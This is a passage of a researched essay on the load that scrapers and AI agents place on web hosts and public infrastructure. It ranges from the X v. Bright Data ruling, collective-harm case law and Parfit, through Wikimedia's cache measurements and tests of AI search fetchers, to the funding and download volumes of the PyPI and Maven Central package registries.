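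This reasoning is persuasive for servers that failed. It is less persuasive for failures that X avoided by buying early, because *Hamidi* requires consequences from a completed tort, and a failure that never happened is hard to describe as such a consequence. However, a strict rule would bring back the perverse incentive that Justice Mosk objected to in *Hamidi*, since X could have kept its claim by letting the site crash. Alsup's approach avoids this incentive but leaves some uncertainty about what would have happened without the new servers.

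The amount would also have been hard to prove. If cost rises in proportion to capacity, spending $100 million on 20% more capacity implies that X would otherwise spend $500 million a year on servers, or $1 billion if the increase was 10%. X's accounts could have shown whether it spent that much. X would also have had to show that it bought the capacity because of scrapers and not to handle surges in human traffic during elections or football matches.

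X's second theory of damage, which did not depend on load, was that without Bright Data's tools, customers would have had to pay X for the data. Alsup allowed this too, for the claim that Bright Data had induced customers to break X's terms, though he warned that the facts might turn out not to support it.

### Which scraper did it?

X called Bright Data a "substantial source" of scraping and argued that, as an industry leader, it "bears the blame for this profusion of scraping". X said that only Bright Data could know exactly how much it contributed. Bright Data accepted that if X had a plausible claim against scrapers in general, X also had one against Bright Data, so Judge Alsup assumed the point without deciding it. The order is therefore weak authority for holding one company responsible for a load that many produced.

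"Industry leader" could mean that Bright Data sent a large share of the requests, which its records might have shown, or that it made scraping easier for others by selling them tools and proxies. Under the second meaning, Bright Data would also be responsible for its customers' requests, and the relevant share might be much larger than the share it sent for its own datasets. An agent provider whose users direct its agents is in a similar position.

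If X proved the full $100 million a year in damage and it was divided by share of requests, Bright Data would owe $5 million a year if it sent 5% of the requests and $50 million if it sent 50%. Even that division could be unfair, because X's own theory was that harm depends on when and where requests arrive. A company that scraped popular pages at night could send half the requests and cause very little of the damage.

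X had a reasonable excuse for not knowing Bright Data's share of the damage. It alleged that Bright Data used millions of constantly changing internet addresses, so the traffic would have looked like many separate visitors in X's logs. When Bright Data objected that a related fraud claim lacked detail, Alsup answered that courts can require less detail about facts that only the defendant knows. Always requiring the host to prove each scraper's share would reward the scrapers that hid best, but holding the best-known company liable for all the damage would punish it partly for being easy to identify.

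### Wheelbarrows, organs and a polluted stream

LawTeacher's *Thorpe v Brumfitt (1873)* (2018) summarises an English case in which several people had independently obstructed the passage to an inn's yard. The innkeeper could not show how much each person had contributed, and Lord Justice James held that the innkeeper did not need to. He reasoned that one wheelbarrow left in a passage may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred may block it, and none of the hundred owners can defend themselves by saying that their own barrow did no damage.

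In *Lambton v. Mellish* (1894), a neighbour asked the court to stop two rival businesses near a common from playing organs to accompany their merry-go-rounds. Justice Chitty rejected one defendant's argument that two lawful noises could not combine into an unlawful one. He held that if each person knows what the other is doing, and the two noises together amount to a nuisance, a court can restrain each of them for their own share. The condition about knowledge does not appear in James's wheelbarrow example. It makes the rule fairer, since someone who plays an organ beside another organ can hear the combined result.

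In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), more than twenty mills and factories discharged waste into a creek in New York. Each discharge alone would have done only nominal harm, but together they made the water foul. The court let a landowner sue all the polluters in one action for an injunction. Otherwise the landowner would have had to sue each one separately, and each could have answered that it had added very little.

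All three cases were about orders to stop, which makes them easier to accept. An order limits what each defendant does from then on, so the court does not have to work out who caused which part of the past harm. A defendant who made a tenth of the noise gives up only that tenth. But making one defendant pay damages for the whole loss charges it for what strangers did. American courts of the period commonly held independent polluters liable only for their own shares, even when those shares were hard to calculate.

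These cases help X with its main difficulty, but they involved different legal claims. Two were about nuisance, which depends on whether the neighbour has to put up with too much overall, and *Thorpe* was about a right of way. Trespass to chattels depends on what the defendant did to the owner's property. To use the older reasoning, a court would have to accept that an impairment produced by all unauthorised visitors together can make each visitor's contact wrongful. The knowledge condition is also harder to meet online, because a scraping company cannot see how busy X's servers are, although it probably knows that it has competitors. A host could fix this by publishing its load, or by sending automated visitors an error message with a request to slow down.

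### Who pays, and how much

The Restatement (Second) of Torts contains the most relevant American rules on damages. Section 433A divides damages when contributors cause separate harms, or when there is a reasonable basis for determining each one's contribution to a single harm. A polluter responsible for a tenth of the waste might then pay a tenth of the damages. If no such basis exists, the harm is indivisible, and each person whose wrongful conduct was a legal cause of it can be liable for all of it. The victim can collect the total only once, and a defendant who pays more than its share may be able to recover some of the money from the others.

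Under Section 433B, once a plaintiff shows that several defendants' wrongful acts combined to cause the harm, a defendant who wants to pay for only part of it must prove that the harm can be divided. This rule would have helped X, since Bright Data was more likely to have the records. But X would first have had to show that Bright Data's conduct was wrongful and contributed to the harm. The drafters also doubted that the rule should apply to very large groups of defendants. They thought it might be unjust, for example, to make one factory pay for all the pollution in a stream when a hundred factories had each added a small but uncertain amount.

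The ordinary test of causation also works poorly when there are many small contributors. Under that test, a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's act. If a hundred barrows block a passage that sixty would have blocked, removing any one would leave it blocked, so by this standard no owner caused the blockage. The Restatement (Third) avoids this result. In one of its examples, three people lean on a parked car and push it over a cliff, although any two would have been enough. Each counts as a cause because each belongs to a group that was sufficient to do the damage.

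Under an exception in section 36 of the Restatement (Third), a person who adds only a trivial amount to such a group is not liable when the harm would have happened anyway. The exception does not protect someone whose small addition made the difference. It makes sense when someone adds a cup of water to a flood from a broken dam, but it works badly when the whole flood consists of such cups, because read literally it excuses everyone. The section was written for negligence and physical harm, so a court could apply it to slow servers only by analogy, and might reasonably refuse where there is no large contributor.

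### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the moral version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, but together the thousand presses leave every victim in agony.

Parfit thought the torturers were obviously acting wrongly, and concluded that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. His condemnation applies most clearly to someone who knows that enough others will act the same way for serious harm to result. This is close to Chitty's condition in *Lambton*, although Parfit was asking what people ought to do, not what a court may order.

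A serious objection is that belonging to a harmful set does not explain what anyone would achieve by refusing to take part. If the victims feel the same pain whether or not one torturer presses the button, that torturer spares nobody any pain by stopping. The group has a strong reason to stop, but each torturer controls only one button. Parfit's example may seem to overcome this objection because torturers want their victims to suffer, which is wrong whatever effect each torturer has. People whose agents check for a campsite have no such aim, so if the torturers' intentions explain our reaction, we can learn little from the example about people who contribute to harm by accident.

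The objection is strong when one act makes no difference, but on a busy server each extra request usually delays the others by a small, calculable amount. Parfit argued separately that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people, and this simpler argument is enough for ordinary congestion. An operator (someone who runs agents) that delays a million people by half a second each has wasted almost six days of other people's time. The argument about sets is needed mainly for all-or-nothing failures, such as a crash that would have happened anyway.

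### A thousand agent operators

Suppose the booking site can handle 1,000 requests a second, and people send it 900. A thousand agent operators, all ignoring a clear prohibition, each send one request every five seconds. Together they add 200 requests a second, which raises the load to 1,100. Each operator supplies 0.1% of the agent traffic that causes the overload. The agents stop after an hour, but the backlog of 360,000 requests takes another hour to clear, and the host loses $1 million.

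If the harm is delay, every operator causes some of it. The average wait over the two hours is three minutes, and removing any one operator would shorten it by about half a second. A court could divide this kind of harm fairly easily, since the operators sent equal amounts at the same time.

Suppose instead that the site crashes when the backlog reaches 60,000 requests, which happens after ten minutes, and that the crash causes the whole $1 million loss. If any one operator had stayed away, the site would have crashed about a second later. Keeping it up for the hour would have required at least 417 of the 1,000 operators to stay away. No single operator was necessary for the crash, although together they caused it.

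| Approach | Result for one operator |
|---|---|
| Ordinary causation test | Liable for a little delay, but not for the crash |
| *Thorpe*, *Lambton* and *Warren* | A court can order it to stop or reduce its own requests; under *Lambton*, it must know about the others |
| Restatement (Second), divisible harm | Pays $1,000 |
| Restatement (Second), indivisible harm | Could owe the full $1 million, though the drafters doubted this for large groups |
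| Restatement (Third), trivial contribution | Pays nothing for the crash |
| Parfit | Acts wrongly if it knows that enough others are doing the same; no amount follows |

The $1,000 result looks the fairest, but suing each operator would cost a host more than that. The $1 million result makes a lawsuit worthwhile and lets the host choose a rich defendant, but that defendant then has to pursue the other 999. The choice between them depends partly on whether a court sees the crash as one event or as the result of measurable amounts of traffic.

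The result changes if one company sends much of the agent traffic. If its share is 42%, the company is a necessary cause of the crash, because the site would have stayed up for the hour without it, but at 41% the site would have crashed anyway. This is why it mattered that X did not know Bright Data's share. A contributor this large could not use the exception for trivial amounts, but under the ordinary test of causation its liability for the crash might depend on a difference of one percentage point.

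An injunction avoids these calculations, but it has to bind enough of the operators. Limiting each of them to one request every 20 seconds would reduce the load to 950 and the average response time to 20 milliseconds. If the host could find and sue only half of them, the load would be 1,025, and the backlog would keep growing.

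## Wikimedia: automated readers and the cost of rarely read pages

X complained that scrapers requested rarely viewed content, which its cache did not hold. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects, has the same problem and has published far more about it. Anyone may copy Wikipedia, so the Foundation objects to the load on its servers rather than to the copying itself. Much of that load comes from programs reading pages that hardly anyone else reads.

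### Why reading everything defeats a cache

Wikimedia has two main data centres, which act as its origin servers, and five caching centres that hold copies of pages closer to readers. If the nearest caching centre has no copy of an article, it forwards the request to a main data centre, which finds or builds the page and sends it back. The caching centre then stores a copy. For a popular article, the main data centre does this work once, and the stored copy may then serve thousands of readers. When nobody has opened an article for months, the main data centre does the same work for a single reader, and the copy sits unused until the cache discards it.

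Caching works well because people mostly read the same pages. *Fifty Shades of Caching and how LLMs Paint it Black* (Mouzeli, 2025) applies to caches the common rule of thumb that 20% of the content attracts 80% of the traffic. In a 2026 talk, *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*, Mouzeli, a Wikimedia engineer, said that Wikimedia's caches serve over 90% of all requests. But a crawler copying the whole site requests every page about once, and since most pages are unpopular, most of its requests are for pages that the cache does not hold.

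Suppose that readers of a smaller encyclopedia send 1,000 requests a second and its cache answers 900 of them. The origin server handles the other 100 and could handle 250. A crawler then adds 100 requests a second, all for pages without a cached copy. Traffic rises by 10%, but the load on the origin doubles.

| Situation | Requests a second | Answered by the cache | Reaching the origin | Mean time at the origin |
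|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 7 ms |
| Crawler added | 1,100 | 900 | 200 | 20 ms |
| Crawler added, and its pages push out others | 1,100 | 860 | 240 | 100 ms |

The origin's load grows by a larger proportion when the cache answers more of the original requests. If the cache had answered 990 of them, the same crawler would have raised the origin's load from 10 requests a second to 110.

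The last row of the table also includes the effect of the crawler displacing pages from the cache. Many caches make room by discarding whatever has gone longest without a request, a rule called "least recently used". Each page the crawler reads counts as recent, so it can displace a page that people open every half hour or so. In the example, the share of people's requests that the cache can answer falls from 90% to 86%. This makes the mean time at the origin five times as long, because the origin is now close to its capacity.

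A different rule for discarding pages could help with this second effect. Wildani and Ahmad, in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, an April 2026 Cloudflare post, report early experiments in which two alternatives seemed to keep people's hit rate the same with or without AI traffic. But the crawler's own requests would still reach the origin. Storing everything in every cache is also impractical. Mouzeli points out that each page exists in many versions for different languages, devices and user settings, that the media files take up petabytes, and that frequent edits make stored copies out of date.

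In *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) sent controlled amounts of AI traffic through a prototype modelled on Wikimedia's system. The prototype ran Varnish, a caching program that Wikimedia also uses. According to a summary in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), the share of requests that missed the cache doubled when AI traffic reached 25% of requests and tripled when it reached 100%.

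These two numbers suggest that the AI traffic did crowd the cache. If people and AI systems had not affected each other's hit rates, a mix with 25% AI traffic would have raised the miss rate by only half, not doubled it, because three quarters of the requests would miss at the old rate and one quarter at three times that rate. If the AI requests come on top of steady human traffic, about 2.7 times as many requests would reach the origin, because there would be a third more requests and they would miss twice as often.

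The exact multiples depend on the size of the cache and on what the AI systems read, so they may not hold for other sites. Wildani and Ahmad found a clear drop in the hit rate on one machine in Cloudflare's live network when they included AI crawlers, but they described the impact as still relatively limited.

### What Wikimedia measured

In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed most of the growth to programs collecting images for AI models, but did not explain how they established the programs' purpose. The figure counts only bytes of media, but later presentations, including Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, shorten it to a 50% increase in bandwidth, which readers could easily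 mistake for a measure of all Wikimedia's traffic.

Mueller and colleagues argue that this growth leaves less room for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, people opened the English Wikipedia article about him more than 2.8 million times in a day. The system handled those views, but many people also played a 90-minute video of Carter's 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic.

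In this account, people caused the surge, but scrapers had already used up some of the spare capacity. If a connection can carry 100 units and scraping has raised its normal load from 40 to 60, a surge of 50 no longer fits. This explanation is plausible, but the episode is modest evidence for it. Mouzeli reports that the announcement of a new pope in 2025 brought six times the usual requests and also about twice the usual bandwidth, and Wikimedia got through it. Which connections carried the extra traffic may have mattered as much as how high the baseline was.

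The better-known finding is that bots made about 35% of pageviews but at least 65% of the traffic that missed the regional caches and reached the main data centres, which Mueller and colleagues call the most expensive traffic. If both percentages count the same kinds of request, a bot's pageview was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to reach the main data centres. The comparison is rough because the 65% covers all of Wikimedia's projects, and Mueller and colleagues do not say whether the 35% does too.

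Wikimedia's staff identified the bots by their behaviour. While moving some systems, they noticed that only a fraction of the resource-intensive traffic ran the JavaScript in Wikimedia's pages, as web browsers usually do. Checking for this is better than trusting the names that programs declare, but it can mistake a reader who has switched JavaScript off for a bot, or a bot that operates a real browser for a person. The second error is probably more common, which fits the wording "at least 65%".

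The test also cannot identify a bot's purpose. The 65% includes search engines, archives and volunteers' own tools, although Chen and colleagues, among others, cite it as a figure for AI bots. It is good evidence that automated reading is expensive, but it doesn't measure how much AI companies contribute to that expense.

More recent figures are scarce. In the 2026 talk, Mouzeli repeated the 50% increase and gave no new share for bots, and Chen and colleagues were still citing the 2025 percentages in November 2026. Mouzeli also said that scraping of uncached content had at times saturated the links between Wikimedia's data centres. This is direct evidence of congestion, while the percentages mainly show cost. Neither Mouzeli nor Mueller and colleagues gave a monetary figure for that cost, but Mouzeli listed network traffic, computing, electricity and the time of engineers called out to find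 the next bot.

### Limits, bulk copies and paid access

Wikimedia first responded by blocking crawlers one at a time, which Petrillo and Müller compare to whack-a-mole. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, evade rate limits or use another bot's name, so a limit meant for one company can also affect others, including Wikimedia's own volunteers. At a 2025 session on Wikimedia's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, roughly 15 to 25 people raised their hands when the presenters asked who used crawlers in their projects. Petrillo and Müller also found that several teams in one firm may each download the same data, so even a cooperative company may not know how much load it causes.

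The Foundation plans to give priority to people and to uses that serve its mission, set different limits for different kinds of user, and move the heaviest users to more efficient routes. These include dumps, which are single files containing a whole body of content, and Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that need large volumes of data.

The Foundation also revised its robot policy in April 2025. Anyone downloading media files should open at most two connections at a time and stay below 25 megabits a second in total. HaeB, a volunteer at Wikipedia's newspaper, *The Signpost*, wondered in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues how long a full copy would take under this limit. Mouzeli puts the media collection at 874 terabytes without thumbnails. At 25 megabits a second, downloading it would take almost nine years.

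The Foundation promises a "right to fork": anyone may copy everything and start a rival site. HaeB argued that this right protects volunteers against bad decisions by the Foundation. Blocking mass downloads would in effect end the right for images, HaeB said, because the Foundation had not published a dump of them for over a decade. On this view, Wikimedia had caused part of its own problem by leaving people who wanted the images no alternative to scraping.

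Birgit Mueller replied that dumps might help researchers and developers but would not necessarily reduce the load from AI companies. These companies want a tool that works on every website, and they were also scraping text that Wikimedia already offered in bulk. Another staff member said that the Foundation was considering new dumps or rate-limited access and did not intend to block all image downloads. Mueller's reply is persuasive about the load, but it doesn't address forking, because a volunteer who wants to start a fork needs a practical way to get the images regardless of what AI companies do.

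A larger objection to the paid route is that it could make Wikimedia dependent on a few AI companies. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) discuss the Foundation's deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and other companies. Small donations from readers had long paid for the servers, so donors were unknowingly subsidising commercial AI training. Charging the heaviest users seems an obvious correction, but Khattar and Kostakis also think the deals come uncomfortably close to enclosure, when landowners fenced off common land for private gain. If a few AI companies supply much of Wikimedia's budget, they can influence its decisions by threatening to leave.

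Khattar and Kostakis propose a levy on high-volume AI use, but they think payment becomes enclosure when the deals are secret, concentrated among a few companies and negotiated without real community oversight. They would cap the share of the budget that any one company or sector can provide, and reserve some of the money for smaller language editions and for contributors.

The companies are buying faster and more reliable delivery, and the content stays free for everyone else, which weakens the comparison with enclosure. The comparison becomes stronger if the free routes get worse as the paid one improves. The nine-year download time for images is a reason to worry about this, though Mueller said users who needed higher limits could get exceptions or use Enterprise. Dependence remains a concern even if the free routes stay open.

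Search engines used to send Wikimedia readers in return for crawling its pages, and some of those readers became editors or donors. AI companies send far fewer. Chowdhury cites a week in June 2025 in which Anthropic's crawlers requested about 70,900 pages for every visit they sent back to a website. By July 2026, Cloudflare's 28-day figure was below 2,000 pages per visit, partly because Anthropic had split its traffic among programs with different purposes. Crawling for training produces no visits by design, so money may be the only return a host can expect from it.

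### How AI search tools add load

AI search tools rely on user-triggered fetchers. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare data showing that these fetches grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. To see how the tools treat the websites they fetch from, they set up two sites, one behind Cloudflare with caching switched off and one that received requests directly. Every page contained unguessable codes, and every address carried a tag for the service under test, so the server logs showed which company's tool had caused each request, even if the fetcher gave a false name.

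Between September and November 2026 they tested the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to software developers, and ran a smaller set of tests on Google's. They also entered questions by hand in ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The main results for the developer tools were:

| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads robots.txt | No | Yes, about once an hour | No request that could be linked to it |
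| Median requests for one question about one page | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after "unavailable, retry after ten seconds" | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7, overlapping |
| Requests after "page not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–7, overlapping |
| Reuses a page for other customers | Yes, for about 30 minutes | Yes, often for a day or more | Yes, often for a day or more |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. Their test was indirect because the file on both sites allowed every visitor, so they could not observe whether a service would ignore a ban. The inference is sound for OpenAI, since a program that never reads the file cannot follow it, and OpenAI says in its documentation that the rules may not apply to fetches a user starts. The evidence on xAI is weaker because its fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser and a request for robots.txt cannot carry a tag, so the researchers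 could not have recognised such a request from xAI.

OpenAI's position has some basis in the robots.txt standard, which sets rules for crawlers and does not mention fetches on behalf of a user. People using browsers don't consult the file either. But the host has to handle the load whoever prompted the request, and a program can send requests for millions of users without any of them noticing that the site is overloaded.

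A server having problems can send a Retry-After header, which tells a client how many seconds to wait before trying again. No service acted on it. OpenAI's service retried before the ten seconds given in the header had passed, which is how a retry storm can start. Anthropic's sent one request and did not retry. This also counts as ignoring the header, but it is better for an overloaded host than waiting and retrying. xAI's requests overlapped whether or not anything had failed, so Chen and colleagues could not identify any retries among them.

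xAI's fetcher is also hard to limit. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks, so a cap on requests per address would almost never apply. It reads only the first half megabyte of a page but downloads all of it each time. With six requests, a 2-megabyte page costs the host 12 megabytes of traffic for an answer based on half a megabyte. However, it did not run JavaScript, so Wikimedia's test would probably identify it as a bot despite its disguise.

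One request per question is a low estimate for ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues gave each service the address of a single page. A tool that has to search for itself may open many pages. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues in which one question to an AI search tool could trigger 10 to 40 fetches.

Reusing fetched pages reduces the number of requests a host receives. In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each answered one customer's question from a copy of the page they had already fetched for another. If users of one service asked about the same page once a minute for a day, the host would receive at least 1,440 requests without reuse. A service that keeps its copy for 30 minutes would send 48, and one that keeps it for a day but fetches it six times would send 6.

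If the 1,440 questions concern 1,440 different pages, reuse saves nothing, and the service that sends six requests for each question sends 8,640. This pattern creates the most work for a host, since its own cache is unlikely to hold those pages either. Reuse by AI companies therefore reduces traffic mainly for pages the host could already serve with little work.

How often each pattern occurs is unclear, because only the companies can see which pages their users ask about. Wildani and Ahmad modelled agents that search repeatedly to improve an answer and found that typically 70% to 100% of their page accesses were to new pages. This result doesn't come from server logs, but if real agents behave the same way, reuse will save little.

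Reuse also has drawbacks for the host. The services largely ignored the headers that specify how long a cache should keep a page, so a correction could take a day or more to reach users, and a host that charges for each fetch would collect one payment for many answers. Failed fetches can also persist, and Anthropic's tool kept reporting a repaired page as broken for up to about 11 hours, the longest delay tested. A site that refuses requests for ten minutes to protect itself may therefore be missing from some answers for the rest of the day. The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app shared pages between users every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for every question.

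### The Community Science Institute

Wikimedia has more than 2,200 servers, engineers on call and a service to sell. The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, is a smaller organization that publishes water quality measurements for the state. Hoetzlein (2025), in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*, counted over 150,000 page hits on the institute's website in 20 days and estimated that bots made 80–95% of them. The hits came from all over the world, which is unusual for data about local streams, and many arrived at regular intervals around the clock.

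Most of these visitors stayed within ordinary rate limits. Hoetzlein estimated that slowing down the fastest addresses would cut the load by 33%. Adding rules for single addresses active for too many hours or days brought the reduction to 54%. The reduction reached 94% only when Hoetzlein's program, Logrip, grouped addresses by network and treated each group as one visitor.

The evidence that bots slowed the site is weaker. The hits average about five a minute, which would strain a server only if the pages needed heavy database work or the requests came in bunches. Hoetzlein reports that two servers became more responsive after blocking but gives no response times, and the load estimates assume that every request occupies the server for the same fixed time. Nobody knew for certain which visitors were people, and the 94% and the original estimate both depend on the same idea of what a bot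 looks like, so their close match is not independent confirmation.

Blocking whole networks can also shut out real visitors. Larger projects have accepted this risk. Wildani and Ahmad report that Fedora, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, blocked traffic from entire countries.

The Community Science Institute's *Terms of Use* allow companies to train AI models on its data and offer the data sets for bulk download, but warn that crawlers, "even when well behaved, can still collectively cause serious performance degradations". This supports Mueller's reply to HaeB, since the crawlers came even though downloading the data in bulk was much easier.

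EFF, a digital-rights group, advises small sites to put a cache in front of their servers, which some companies provide free for non-commercial use, and to replace pages built from a database with static files. Static files are probably the better protection against a program that reads every page, because even a page that isn't in the cache takes little computation to serve. But someone has to convert the pages, and a searchable database is harder to convert than a set of articles. Selling faster access, as Wikimedia does, is unlikely to pay for that work, because a company that wants the Institute's data can already download it for free.

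## Public package registries: free downloads at machine volume

A package registry is a public server that stores packages, which are pieces of software that programmers can reuse. The Python Package Index (PyPI) holds Python packages, Maven Central holds Java packages, and Open VSX holds extensions for code editors. Registries are much easier to cache than Wikipedia because a package file never changes after it is published. PyPI's cache serves nearly 99% of requests, but its cloud spending still rose 69% in the year to July 2026, and very few people maintain the service.

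### Why every build may call a registry

Most programs depend on packages that other people wrote, and those packages depend on others, so one application may need hundreds. A build assembles them into a working program. A programmer's laptop keeps the packages it has already downloaded, but many teams also use continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests a project after every change. CI often uses a new machine for each run and deletes it afterward, so each run downloads all the packages again unless the team saves them elsewhere.

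AI agents multiply these runs. Suppose an application needs 60 packages and a programmer submits four changes a day, so CI downloads 240 packages a day. If the programmer instead directs ten agents that each set up a fresh machine and submit four changes a day, the 10 installations and 40 CI runs download 3,000 packages. The programmer pays the agent provider, and may pay a cloud company for the build machines, but pays the registry nothing.

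Eight organisations, including the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the operators of PyPI, Maven Central and Open VSX, complained in September 2025 about how public package registries are funded. Their statement, *Open infrastructure is not free* (OpenSSF, 2025), says that a few donors and companies pay most of the costs while most large commercial users contribute nothing. They blamed waste on builds that run without caching and on security scanners that download packages in bulk, and said that AI agents were adding to it. They proposed funding in proportion to use and paid tiers for heavy users, but called the situation "not (yet) a crisis".

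In OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (May 2026), twelve organisations announced a working group, hosted by the Linux Foundation, in which registries share ways of raising money and running their services. The organisations expected registries to serve over 10 trillion downloads in 2026, more than a billion an hour. Much of Part II concerns work that download counts do not measure, such as recovering accounts, settling who owns a package name and removing malicious software.

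New packages add to that work, and a cache cannot handle the extra work. PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025, about 360 a day, and was gaining nearly 900 a day in 2026.

### PyPI's bill and its staff

The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit, runs PyPI. In August 2026, its director of engineering described the costs in *How AWS Powers PyPI and the PSF*. As of 2026, PyPI receives about 13 billion requests a day, including file downloads, and sends out around 10 petabytes of package data. Fastly donates the cache that handles most of these requests, so only about one in seventy reaches the origin servers.

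These figures work out to roughly 150,000 requests a second, of which just over 2,000 miss the cache and reach the origin. If the cache hit rate fell from 98.6% to 97.1%, the load on the origin would double.

PyPI's spending with Amazon Web Services (AWS), its main cloud provider, was 69% higher in July 2026 than in July 2025. Over the previous eight years, its use of AWS credits had grown by 25% in total, or about 3% a year, while daily requests rose from millions to billions. The recent rise is a clear break from that trend, but comparing two single months may exaggerate it, and PyPI also reports a 40% increase "across the trailing twelve months".

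When Fastly has no copy of a package file, it normally fetches one from the storage company Backblaze and turns to AWS only if that fails. AWS mostly handles work that a cache cannot do, such as uploads, logins and searches, so the 69% does not measure growth in downloads. PyPI reports that spending on computing, search and load balancing rose by 30% to 80%, and attributes this partly to more people and machines using the service.

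Donations hide most of the cost of hosting PyPI. AWS credits cover nearly all of its AWS bill. PyPI does not state the bill in dollars, but it says losing a sponsor could cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. The bandwidth Fastly donates is probably worth far more. At an assumed one cent a gigabyte, sending out 10 petabytes a day would cost $100,000 a day. The PSF signed a five-year agreement with Fastly in 2024, but AWS renews its credits one year at a time.

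Staff are harder to get as a donation. One and a half full-time employees handle new features, security reports and daily maintenance for PyPI, and another answers support requests. Only the director of engineering works full time on infrastructure, and that work also covers other PSF services. The staff shortage can raise costs. PyPI is moving to a system that adds and removes machines as demand changes, but the move is slow with so few people. Until it is finished, PyPI keeps enough machines running at all times to handle its busiest hour.

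There is little sign that this traffic has slowed PyPI. Some downloads failed for about two weeks in August 2026, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the failures to a faulty configuration at one of Fastly's locations and separate bugs in PyPI's settings. During the investigation, two broken download programs caused 41,315 errors in one day. That was only about three errors per million requests, but an engineer still had to find the cause and change the settings. The documented harm at PyPI is therefore cost and staff time, and congestion is a future risk.

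### One default in thousands of projects

A build can avoid most downloads by saving its packages from one run to the next. Many Python projects do this with setup-uv, a script that installs the tool uv on GitHub's CI machines. Until July 2026, the script saved packages by default but first deleted any that had been downloaded pre-built, so the next run downloaded those from PyPI again even after restoring the rest.

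The deletion had a sensible origin. A uv developer had studied a project whose saved packages took up 2.2 gigabytes, almost all of it two enormous machine-learning packages, and found that restoring thousands of files could take longer than downloading them again. In Marsh, *Change prune-cache default to false*, the same developer tested several kinds of project and concluded that this one was not typical. Four of the tests show how the interests of PyPI and its users can differ:

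| Test project | Repeated downloads per run, old default | Time with old default | Time with new default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | 6 | 1.5–1.7 s | 0.6–1.0 s |
| Scientific computing | 19 | 8.9–12.1 s | 8.2–16.0 s |
| Large-scale data processing (PySpark) | 4 | 5.0–7.0 s | 9.9–21.1 s |
| Machine learning on graphics chips | 40 | 33.3–36.7 s | 30.2–67.9 s |

If 10,000 projects like the web application each run 50 builds a day, the old default causes 3 million unnecessary downloads a day. That is only six per build, so no project's owner has much reason to notice. The true number could be far higher, since uv accounts for about half of the PyPI downloads identified as coming from CI, according to an estimate Marsh cites.

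Changing the default stops the requests from being sent, however many projects use the script, and the owners do not have to know about the problem. More servers would let PyPI answer the 3 million requests, but it would need to keep adding them as the number of projects grew. PyPI therefore considers such a fix better than anything it can do on its own side. It gives no figure for the traffic saved, and since Fastly answers most downloads, much of the saving probably goes to Fastly instead of reducing PyPI's AWS bill.

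The change also shifts some of the burden to GitHub, which now stores about 2.3 gigabytes between runs for the machine-learning project instead of 16 megabytes. A team that uses PySpark can still switch the deletion back on to make its builds finish at least three seconds sooner, but PyPI and its donors then pay for four more downloads each time. Projects that specify an older version of the script will keep the old default until they update.

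This kind of waste doesn't require bad intent. Sonatype's *Free Isn't Free* likewise attributes the waste in Java to build tool defaults and design decisions that nobody checked at scale. Defaults may matter even more when agents set up projects, since an agent without caching instructions will probably leave them unchanged.

### A few heavy users, or a few large networks

Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, measured how unevenly the registry is used. Its *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons* reports that 1% of internet addresses consumed 83% of the bandwidth, and that many of these addresses belonged to some of the world's largest companies. On average, each address in that group used about 480 times as much bandwidth as an address outside it.

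*Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) reports newer figures from Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, that show the same pattern: less than 1% of addresses accounted for 82% of consumption, and the three largest cloud companies accounted for 80% of traffic.

However, the number of addresses can differ greatly from the number of users. One company may look like a smaller user than it is because it spreads its builds over thousands of addresses, and a cloud company may make thousands of small users look like a single large one by sending their traffic through one address. The 80% figure could mean that three companies use Maven Central heavily themselves, or equally that most of the world's builds run on computers rented from them. Both are probably true to some extent, but readers cannot tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

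If a few hundred organisations cause most of the load, a registry can contact them and ask them to cache or pay. If the load comes from a million small customers of three cloud companies, the registry has to persuade those companies to act on their customers' behalf, for example by running a shared cache. Either is easier than finding a million separate agent users, as a host would have to do in court.

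None of these figures separates AI agents from ordinary automated builds. An agent installs a package with the same command as a person, and its code changes start the same CI runs. PyPI names agents as one cause of its growth but doesn't say how much they contribute. The Eclipse Foundation, the non-profit that runs Open VSX, says in *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* that a developer directing dozens of agents can create as much load as twenty or more traditional users, though this is an illustration, not a measurement.

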